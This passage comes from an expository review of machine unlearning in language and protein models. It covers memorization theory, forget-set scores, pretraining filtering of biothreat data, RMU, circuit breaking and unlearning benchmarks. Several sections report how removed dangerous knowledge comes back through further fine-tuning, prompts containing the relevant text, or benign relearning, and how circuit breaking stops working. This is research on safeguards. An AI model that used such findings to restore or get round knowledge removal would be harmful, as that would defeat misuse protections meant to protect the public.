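Experiments on text give a more complicated answer. Baluta and colleagues trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on pairs of English and German sentences. They added ordinary sentence pairs and random strings of ten letters and digits, each appearing 1, 10 or 100 times. They then tried to remove groups of 512 by gradient ascent, and compared the result with a model trained on none of the additions.

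They measured memorization with a version of *exposure*, which ranks an item's loss among the losses on n similar items that the model never saw:

exposure = log₂ n − log₂ rank.

When a string is compared with 10,000 unseen strings, its exposure is 13.3 if it has the lowest loss and about 1 if its loss is typical of the unseen strings. Baluta and colleagues used a smoother version of this ranking and adjusted it with the reference model.

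After one pass through the random strings, which took 16 steps, their average exposure was still above 1, so the model hadn't completely forgotten them, but its translation quality had barely changed. When the ascent steps used ordinary sentences instead, exposure and translation quality both fell much faster. Similar sentences elsewhere in the training data also lost exposure, although the ascent steps never used them.

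The random strings were therefore slower to remove, but removing them did less damage. Within the ordinary sentences, those that the reference model found harder also had a slightly better balance between forgetting and damage. (The introduction to the paper's experiments states the opposite, but this is what the measurements show.)

Some of the damage was avoidable. After a full pass, the model's losses on the ordinary sentences no longer resembled the reference model's, but stopping earlier gave a closer match. The two models' losses probably differed little to begin with on a sentence that appeared only once and resembled many others, so it may have been best to do almost nothing. The experiment used only one reference model and no training on retained data, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs or how much of the damage such training would have prevented.

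### When weak overlap makes removal easier

Theoretical work from one research group differs on whether memorization makes examples harder to remove. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, treat highly memorized forget sets as the hard case. Their method uses one part of the network to preserve retained knowledge and lets the other part overfit the forget set to remove it. They report that the method's advantage is largest on highly memorized sets. But Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, argue that more memorization makes removal easier.

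Chang and Khanna study a network that fits all its training data, so every example's gradient is zero. They ask what happens if the weights start a tiny distance from that solution and each step combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. If the distance shrinks, the network returns to its original solution and unlearning fails. They count unlearning as successful if the distance grows and the network leaves that solution.

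The outcome depends on whether the losses of the two sets curve in the same directions. For example, suppose the step size is 0.1, with weights of 0.3 on ascent and 0.7 on descent. In a direction where both losses have a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.96, and less than 2% of it remains after 100 steps. If only the forget set's loss curves in that direction, each step multiplies the distance by 1.03, and it grows 19-fold in 100 steps. The full theorems also include the randomness of small batches, which can drive the network away even when the average step would not.

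When training examples share only a weak signal, a network has to memorize the noise in each one. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the examples' losses should have little curvature in common, and the network should leave its original solution more easily. The proof of this last step is weak, however, because it compares upper bounds on shared curvature for weak and strong signals. These bounds differ by at most a factor of two, and they don't establish that the actual amounts differ.

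Chang and Khanna added random noise to CIFAR-10 images to increase memorization. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with weak noise and 5.6 with strong noise, although the results varied widely between runs. Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of 2.3. A loss of 5.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.4% for the correct label, far below the 10% expected by chance, so the loss may have risen well above what retraining would produce. The test measured how quickly the loss rose but did not measure how close the network came to a retrained one.

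Much of the disagreement comes from the update rule. Suppose a batch contains 32 deleted examples that all pull equally hard on the weights. One direction in the weights affects every deleted and retained example, and another affects only a single deleted example. The table gives the push towards forgetting in each direction during one step, with negative numbers for a push away from forgetting.

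| Update | Shared direction | Direction private to one example |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the forget set | 1 | 0.03 |
| Ascent (weight 0.3) plus descent (weight 0.7) | −0.4 | 0.009 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | −1 | 0 |

Ascent alone quickly removes what all the examples share, which damages the rest of the model, as happened with the ordinary sentences. It removes private details slowly but with little damage, as happened with the random strings. Adding descent protects the shared knowledge, so only the private details disappear, as Chang and Khanna predict. Fine-tuning alone can't remove a private detail, as in the earlier linear model with a single odd feature. Real images fall between the ordinary sentences and the random strings, since even a highly memorized photograph shares some features with others.

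The speed at which a model learns an example may also poorly predict how hard the example is to remove. Pan, Ying and colleagues, in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, compared the two across image and text datasets and found rank correlations of only about 0.2 or less in either direction. They conclude that the examples a model learns most easily are often the hardest to delete. Their own curvature measurements suggest the opposite, because examples with high curvature tended to be both harder to learn and harder to remove.

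This seems to conflict with Zhao and Triantafillou's results, because average confidence during training, which was useful for splitting forget sets, also measures how early a network learns an example. But Pan and colleagues measured ease of learning by how well an example's gradients during training align with its gradient at the start, and difficulty of removal by the number of steps needed to push the example's influence below a fixed threshold. The tug-of-war score measures how closely the final accuracies match those from retraining, so an example can fall below Pan and colleagues' threshold quickly and still leave accuracies far from those of a retrained model.

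## Is dangerous specialist knowledge rare in the sense the theory uses?

Some developers hope to use unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, such as specialist knowledge about dangerous pathogens or toxic chemicals. Few people write about these subjects, but that may not make the knowledge rare in the sense Feldman's theory uses. A singleton in that theory is one labelled example whose label can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Specialist knowledge may appear in dozens of papers with different wording, and textbooks may imply some of it. The theory therefore may not predict that models memorize this knowledge, or that deleting it creates an unusually large starting gap.

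Calling dangerous specialist knowledge "long-tail" doesn't settle whether it is rare in the theory's sense. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes specialist subjects in the long tail, alongside little-used languages and obscure history, but finds no agreed definition of the term. Many studies count only how often a fact or name appears, whereas Feldman's argument also depends on how well the rest of the data predict it.

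### From one document to a set of documents

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the memorization score to text by measuring how accurately a model predicts each successive token of a document, rather than whether it predicts a correct label. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Unusual text, such as tables and passages in capitals, had the highest scores, followed by news reports of specific events. The hardest text had low scores because even models trained on it predicted it badly.

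Near-copies also lowered the score. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. A lower score is appropriate if the owner has to delete only one article, since a retrained model would learn much the same text from the copies, but it is misleading if the owner wants to remove all the information the articles report.

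Zhang and colleagues defined the score only for single documents, but the same comparison works for a whole forget set U and a question q:

mem(U, q) = Pr[model trained on S answers q correctly] − Pr[model trained on S\U answers q correctly].

Using a question instead of the document's own wording matters because a model can learn a fact from one paper and state it in the words of another.

Suppose 20 papers state the same fact and nothing else in the data implies it. A model trained on none of them answers correctly 5% of the time, and each paper added to its training data closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 95%. With k papers, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.8^k.

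| Papers removed | Papers left | Chance of a correct answer | Gap from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 94.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 93.7% | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 10 | 85.3% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 2 | 37.4% | 56.6 points |
| 19 | 1 | 23.0% | 71.0 points |
| 20 | 0 | 5.0% | 89.0 points |

Removing all 20 papers reduces the model to guessing, but removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Each paper scores only 0.003 on its own, and the 20 scores add up to 0.05, far below the set's score of 0.89. An owner who checked the papers one at a time would conclude that none needed unlearning.

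The owner also cannot extend the single-paper figure to all 20 papers with the group rule from differential privacy, which multiplies ε by the number of examples removed. Removing the first paper requires an ε of only about 0.04, and 20 times that is 0.8, but removing all 20 requires at least 2.9. The rule applies only when the bound on one removal holds for every dataset, including one with a single paper left. Removing that last paper lowers the chance from 23% to 5%, which by itself requires an ε of 1.5.

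Random subsets, like those Zhang and colleagues used, only partly solve the problem. A random quarter of the data contains about five of the 20 papers, so each paper matters more, and its estimated score rises to about 0.07. To measure the set's score, the owner has to leave out all 20 papers together.

The owner must also find all 20 papers. If a search finds only 18, the retrained model has a 37% chance of answering correctly. According to Qiu and colleagues, researchers usually turn a request to forget a person, book or other entity into a list of sample texts about it. Those texts may not include every document the model learned from.

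### Facts stated once

If only one document states a fact and nothing else implies it, a retrained model can only guess, so the starting gap depends on whether the original model learned the fact. By Feldman's theorem, a learner close to the best achievable accuracy will have fitted most of its singletons, but language models have often fallen well short of that. With the learning curve above, a fact stated in only one paper has a gap of 18 points, about a fifth of the gap for the set of 20.

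*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training, how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that trained further on documents about rarely mentioned entities learned little or nothing lasting about those entities.

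Repetition may not help either if the model is too small. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after about 3,000 repetitions of each. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%, a threshold that is lower for larger models. Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its average loss most, so it can fail to learn a whole set of facts until storing them would reduce the loss more than storing other text.

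A developer who tests deletion on a small model could therefore find no starting gap and wrongly expect none in a large one. The thresholds in these experiments are far above any specialist literature's share of real training data, so they don't indicate how large a model must be to learn such a literature.

More recent models retain much more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models passages from Wikipedia that stopped just before a fact. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models could supply 95 to 98% of the missing facts. Gemini 3 Pro supplied 94.5% for the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% for the most-viewed fifth. But when it was asked about the facts it could supply, without the passage or time to reason, it reliably answered questions about only 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones.

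Plain questions can thus understate both what a model learned and what remains after unlearning. But Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views, so their "rare" facts aren't necessarily singletons. They chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, and a fact from an obscure page may also appear elsewhere. The results therefore don't establish that these models learn most facts from a single mention.

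### Facts repeated within a small literature

When a fact appears only in a small literature, deleting one paper should have little effect on how well the retrained model answers questions about that fact. Deleting all the papers should reduce its answers to guesses, unless it can infer the fact from something else.

To test the effect of removing whole sets of documents, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, then trained another without any document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of selected trivia questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but about as well as the first on questions that had few, because both models did badly on those.

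This is the opposite of what one would expect from single-example scores, which are lowest for well-covered facts. But the experiment was imprecise. It removed about 30% of the collection and shortened training by the same proportion, which made the retrained model slightly worse in general. In a hand check, only about 60% of the documents the search selected contained information relevant to the question.

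Specialist literatures lie between these extremes. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and scored the accuracy of each reference from 0 to 1. In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic raised the average score by about 0.08. A tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.22 in three of the four model families. A larger model can therefore have a large starting gap on a literature that a small model barely learns. But a model can remember a paper's title and authors without knowing its contents, and the models chose which references to list, so they probably favoured well-known ones.

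How often a fact appears in training affects its removal as well as its learning. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models scored around 80% on questions about both the frequent and the infrequent biographies. Krishnan and colleagues then tried to remove facts about people's employers, using gradient ascent on questions and answers about them. In the smallest model, scores on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when asked to complete the biographies instead, the model still scored about 20 points higher on the frequent ones.

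The same pattern appeared for real facts, such as capital cities and book authors, in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. In some tests the model stopped giving the frequent facts as answers, but its true-or-false judgments about them hardly changed. In the biography experiment, larger models also kept more of the underlying text while losing the ability to answer questions about it.

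Krishnan and colleagues didn't compare the results with retrained models, but a model that had never seen an invented biography could only guess its details, so whatever survived in that experiment is part of the remaining gap. The frequent biographies were harder to remove, although single-document scores would predict the opposite. The set score doesn't predict the difference either, because the starting gap was about the same for both groups. If the result carries over, facts from a small literature should be easier to remove than common knowledge, as long as the unlearning method covers the different ways of stating them.

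### Conclusions that follow from ordinary textbooks

A retrained model can also infer facts that no remaining document states. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) gives the example of two sentences, one saying that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and the other that John's house is in Washington. Together they imply that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday. The experts at the roundtable agreed that exact unlearning guarantees nothing about such latent information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about safety, noting that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

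Feldman's theory predicts a small gap for these conclusions, because the other data already predict the answer. The size of the gap depends on how well the model reasons. For example, the original model might state a conclusion correctly 95% of the time because a specialist paper spelled it out, while the retrained model has to derive it in five independent steps.

| Reliability of each step | Retrained model reaches the conclusion | Starting gap |
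|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 62 points |
| 95% | 77% | 18 points |
| 99% | 95% | almost none |

The training data are the same in every row, so deleting the paper that states a conclusion achieves less as models reason better. Real derivations are more complicated, since a model can check its work or try again, and one missing measurement can make the conclusion impossible to derive.

Calderon and colleagues' study gives some evidence of how much models can infer. When its models had time to reason, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they could complete in context but not recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of those they could not complete at all. But most of these facts were the kind one has to look up, so the 5 to 20% figure probably understates how well models can infer conclusions that follow from general principles.

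In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reach conclusions that their training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. They trained models to propose materials with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. The models produced some correct answers that became available only after their training data ended, so a model can produce a result even when its training data never states it.

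But a model that proposes plausible candidates also proposes false ones. If a candidate has on average a probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of true to false proposals is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.1, the model gives nine wrong answers for each right one, and someone has to test them. The original model, trained on the specialist paper, might give the right answer directly. A comparison that checks only whether the right answer ever appears would miss that difference.

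### Where the theorem ends

Feldman's theorem implies a large starting gap only for singletons whose labels the other data don't predict, and only for learners close to the best achievable accuracy. For a set of documents, the score is high by definition if the original model can answer a question that a model trained without the set can't.

Applying this to dangerous specialist knowledge is an extrapolation. It assumes that the model was large enough to learn the material and that no remaining document states or implies it. It also assumes that how well the model answers questions is a good measure of someone's ability to cause harm with its help. The experiments on rare facts used trivia, news, invented biographies, Wikipedia and scholarly references, so they didn't test any of these assumptions on dangerous material.

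The theory applies equally to dangerous and harmless knowledge. Twenty papers on the history of a village should produce the same gap as 20 papers on a toxin, if the other data contain equally little about both. There is also no general reason to expect the *largest* gap for specialist knowledge. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, removing all the relevant documents had the largest effect on common facts. In practice, though, a developer might find every paper in a small literature, whereas common facts are almost impossible to remove without deleting much of the web.

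### Removing data, removing knowledge and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that discussions of unlearning often confuse different aims. A developer can remove data by leaving certain documents out of training. Removing knowledge is less well defined, because other documents may imply the same facts. Preventing an output depends on the whole system, including its filters, and on what the user types.

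The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but did include people's own photographs of the character, and the model could still draw him. With a language model, a user can also supply the deleted information in the prompt. For example, a model retrained without a specialist paper may still explain it to someone who pastes it in.

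The argument also makes it harder to use a retrained model as the standard. When a person withdraws from a study, that largely determines which data belong in the forget set, but for a dangerous subject the developer has to choose. If the developer chooses a narrow set, the dangerous conclusions remain easy to infer from the rest of the data, while a wide set could remove school chemistry. Two developers could each match their own retrained model exactly and still produce models with very different capabilities.

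Removing a whole topic may still be useful. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may make some outputs less likely, though they deny that it can guarantee anything about outputs. Someone planning misuse may need many correct answers in a row, so a lower success rate on each could matter. In the five-step example, suppose the removed literature had also helped with the intermediate steps. If losing it cut their reliability from 95% to 80%, the chance of reaching the conclusion would fall from 77% to 33%.

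Kandpal and colleagues' retraining supports this reply for trivia, where removing the relevant documents clearly reduced what the model could answer. The reply may be weaker for a technical subject, where a model can fill some of the gaps from general science, or for a user who already has the papers. A proper test would compare a language model pretrained without data on a dangerous topic with a similar model trained on everything.

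## How do language models with knowledge removed compare with models that never saw it?

The closest thing to a retrained large language model comes from pretraining data filtering, in which a developer leaves chosen material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several language models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the data, and the others on data without documents related to biological threats.

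A model trained on filtered data is almost exactly the model that retraining without the removed documents would produce. It trained on some of the remaining documents twice to reach the same number of tokens, which corresponds to the stopping rule that fixes the number of steps. But the developer wanted to remove a subject, and how closely the model matches one that never saw that subject depends on how much of the relevant text the filter caught.

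O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and discarded only 4.96% of the data.

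On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably much lower in the pretraining data. The list flagged 35 million of about 410 million documents, while the classifier rated fewer than 4 million as more likely relevant than not. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the discarded documents were irrelevant. At a 98% catch rate, the list would also leave about 70,000 relevant documents in the data. It may miss more on ordinary web pages, because most of the relevant test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them.

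Discarding whole documents is also an imprecise way to remove knowledge that appears in fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. For the same loss of ability on medical text, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

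The largest models tested had 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation.

### Failing the same test for different reasons

A model may fail a test because it never learned the material, or because later training stopped it from using what it had learned. Measuring how much more training the model needs to acquire the removed knowledge can help distinguish these cases. Researchers usually measure this in tokens, training steps or computation, and often stop counting when the model does as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

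Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight v and then by a weight w, and the correct overall multiplier is 4. Training has set both weights to 2. The owner then suppresses the answer by setting v to 0 and leaving w at 2. A second network was never trained, so both its weights are still at their starting value of 0.01. Both networks now output practically zero.

With gradient steps of size 0.001, the suppressed network gets within 10% of the correct multiplier after about 370 steps, and the untrained one after about 1,600. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the surviving w lets v recover quickly.

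Rathi and Radford found a similar difference in language models. They compared filtering with RMU, which changes a trained model to move its internal activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so it seemed to have less medical knowledge. But to catch up with the unfiltered model, it needed only two thirds as many tokens as the document-filtered model and a thirteenth as many as the token-filtered model.

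In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model altered with RMU caught up after 50 steps of training on the removed subject, or 13 million tokens. A model trained on strictly filtered data took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens.

The further training doesn't have to be about the removed subject. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. A model retrained without that content ideally would not, since it has nothing to recover.

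### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological threats. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868.

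They ran a second test without giving the model the list of choices. The model assigned a probability to each answer separately, and they counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
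| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they beat guessing by roughly half of the unfiltered model's 18-point margin. They may have learned some answers from documents that the filter missed, inferred others from general biology, or eliminated implausible choices. Elimination probably accounts for part of the margin, because the strongly filtered model still scored 49% on the 405 easily guessed questions.

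Lack of practice with the test format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both improved by only about two points.

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The largest difference was on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% without filtering to 54% with the weak filter. Removing documents about biological threats is unlikely to have caused that improvement directly, so differences of a point or two between these models are probably not meaningful. Even the most computationally demanding version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation for training.

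O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which they applied to the unfiltered model after training to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. They also tried a version that trains the model against deliberate disturbances to those activations. Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking had similar results. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more, but filtering did better when the models rated each answer separately.

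The difference was much larger after further training. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the removed subject throughout 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much training as the altered models withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly made circuit breaking stop working.

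O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much training in absolute terms, at about 0.06% of the tokens originally used to train the models. They argue that suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. They did not measure how much harder it would be to collect truly dangerous material.

### Where filtering did worse

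Filtering was less effective than circuit breaking when the prompt included several worked examples of similar questions. It was also less effective on multiple-choice questions when the researchers optimised disturbances to the models' internal activations. This second weakness disappeared when the models rated each answer separately, so the disturbances may have improved the models' guessing more than their knowledge.

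A larger weakness appeared when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, as expected, since a retrained model can still use information in its prompt. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no model withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt.

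Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for ways of behaving. O'Brien and colleagues tested two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training that encouraged it to comply with harmful requests, and it was more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to prompts containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the data, whereas a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any of it.

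A model never trained on a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions roughly twice as often as the unfiltered one, but was not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The filtered models' activations also distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model's, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole subject, but might find it hard to block only parts of it.

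### Does filtering last longer in larger models?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied how the effects of filtering change with model size. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as other language models predict words. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens, with and without viral proteins in the data.

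Filtering made more difference in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved more with size. One test compared the models' predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when the training data excluded viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

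Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on viral proteins and measured how much computation these models needed to match unfiltered models of the same size. These are the results for models trained with the broadest filter, when predicting missing parts of proteins from one large group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Computation to recover, in exaFLOPs |
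|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

The cost of relearning rose steeply with model size, but even for the largest model the computation cost only $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. For proteins, most of the relevant data are already public.

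Part of the increase comes from larger models using more computation per token. The model with 3 billion parameters uses 4.1 times as much as the one with 650 million. If both needed the same number of tokens, the larger model would need about 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range. The number of tokens needed clearly increased between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but these measurements don't establish that it increased again at 3 billion.

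Larger models did not recover with fewer tokens, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected. They improved faster at each step, but they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this outweighed the faster learning.

Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite for medical text, because their larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up. But they increased the amount of pretraining with model size, while Maiwald and colleagues kept it fixed. The amount of training needed to relearn the material can rise in absolute terms and still fall as a share of pretraining, so whether filtering becomes more or less durable with size depends on which of the two is measured.

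The protein study used only one architecture, with one training run for each combination of size and filter. It also measured how well models predict protein properties, which doesn't directly indicate how much the models could help someone cause harm.

### Models that are harder to teach than an ignorant one

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered models more resistant to relearning by adding false documents about biological threats to the last stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned enough biological vocabulary from the false documents to exploit patterns in the answers.

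In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a different approach. They again used medicine as the subject to remove, and trained models with 113 million to just over 1 billion parameters. They ranked documents by medical content and left out the highest-ranked ones, which contained 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents.

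They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted new ones as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many million tokens this took. They applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
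| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

At the largest size, the RMU model scored slightly lower on medical questions than the suppressed model before the extra training, but it relearned about 14 times faster. Judged by an ordinary test alone, the RMU model's knowledge removal would have wrongly seemed more durable.

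The ordinary training steps between the gradient ascent steps probably repaired much of the damage that ascent usually does. The largest suppressed model's loss on general web text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, and 0.03 higher than with filtering alone. Its loss on the correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, while filtering alone raised that loss by 0.44. In the smallest model, suppression without filtering also made the knowledge harder to relearn, but it did more damage for the same benefit.

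The tiny network with two weights shows how a model can be harder to teach than an untrained one. Suppose the owner pushes the weights past the point of zero output, to v = 1 and w = −0.999, so that the output is about −1. The network then takes about 2,300 steps to get within 10% of the correct multiplier, compared with 1,600 from the ordinary starting weights. Both weights have to shrink almost to zero, where the gradients are tiny, before w can change sign. Something similar may happen in a large network, but Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the mechanism.

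The factor of 20 needs some qualification. Every model eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi also weakened the suppression at the largest size to limit its side effects, so the trend across sizes doesn't come from one fixed method. They pretrained each model only once. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models at the two largest sizes lost their advantage over the token-filtered ones when the extra training ran longer.

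The target, matching the unfiltered model, may also have been too easy to reach. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages and received no extra training on medical papers, so a filtered model could match it partly by learning how such papers are written, before it had regained much medical knowledge. This may help explain why the model that was only filtered reached the target after just 0.1 million tokens here but needed 92 million in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The number of tokens needed to relearn is useful for comparing methods within one study, but not for comparing studies that use different texts and targets.

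Even so, suppression and filtering were compared on equal terms, and suppressed models resisted relearning better at every size. A model can therefore be more resistant than one that never saw the data, which serves only as a reference point. Suppression makes a model worse by the standard of unlearning, because the model behaves less like one that never saw the documents. Relative to the unfiltered model, loss on medical questions rose by 4.1 in the largest suppressed model but by only 1.3 with filtering alone. A hospital that has to honour a patient's withdrawal needs a close match to the retrained model, while a developer worried about misuse may prefer a model that matches less closely but is harder to teach the removed knowledge.

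### Benchmarks with a true retrained model

Researchers can make an exact comparison with a retrained model if they add the material to an existing model by fine-tuning, because they then have to repeat only the fine-tuning. Two benchmarks from 2024 use this approach: TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, and MUSE, which *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes as a test of removing books and news articles. MUSE checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether an attacker can tell that the model trained on it.

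TOFU's main test measures the probability a model assigns to true answers relative to other answers. *K-Bench* (2026) explains that it compares the whole distribution of these ratios with the distribution for a model never trained on the forget set.

Later work often dropped this comparison. Yoon and colleagues found that several papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted unlearning as successful if the answers no longer appeared. MUSE compares its privacy results with a retrained model, but treats lower scores for recitation and question answering as better, even if they fall below the retrained model's.

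Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, applied six unlearning methods to TOFU at five learning rates and calculated a privacy score. The score is about −100 before unlearning and 0 for the retrained model, and it becomes positive when the forget set looks less familiar than text the model has never seen. With negative preference optimization, the score ranged from −100 to +52 depending on the learning rate. Five of the six methods reached or passed 0 at some learning rate, but nothing in the methods made them stop there.

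A common summary score for TOFU can even be higher for a model that overshoots the target than for the retrained model. The retrained model scored 0.641, while one unlearning method scored 0.692 with a privacy score of +54. A researcher who picks settings by the summary score would therefore choose the model that overshot.

Luong and Chen's own method, SHIFT, estimates the retrained model's weights. It first moves the weights part of the way back toward their values from before fine-tuning. Then it trains briefly on the retain set, which restores whatever the retained data support. What isn't restored should be what the model learned only from the forget set.

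In the earlier linear model with a single odd feature, training from zero gave weights of (2, 5, 0), and retraining without the odd example would give (2, 0, 0). Moving the original weights halfway back to zero gives (1, 2.5, 0). Training on the retained examples then restores the first weight, giving (2, 2.5, 0). The total change from the original model is (0, −2.5, 0), and doubling that change gives exactly the retrained model.

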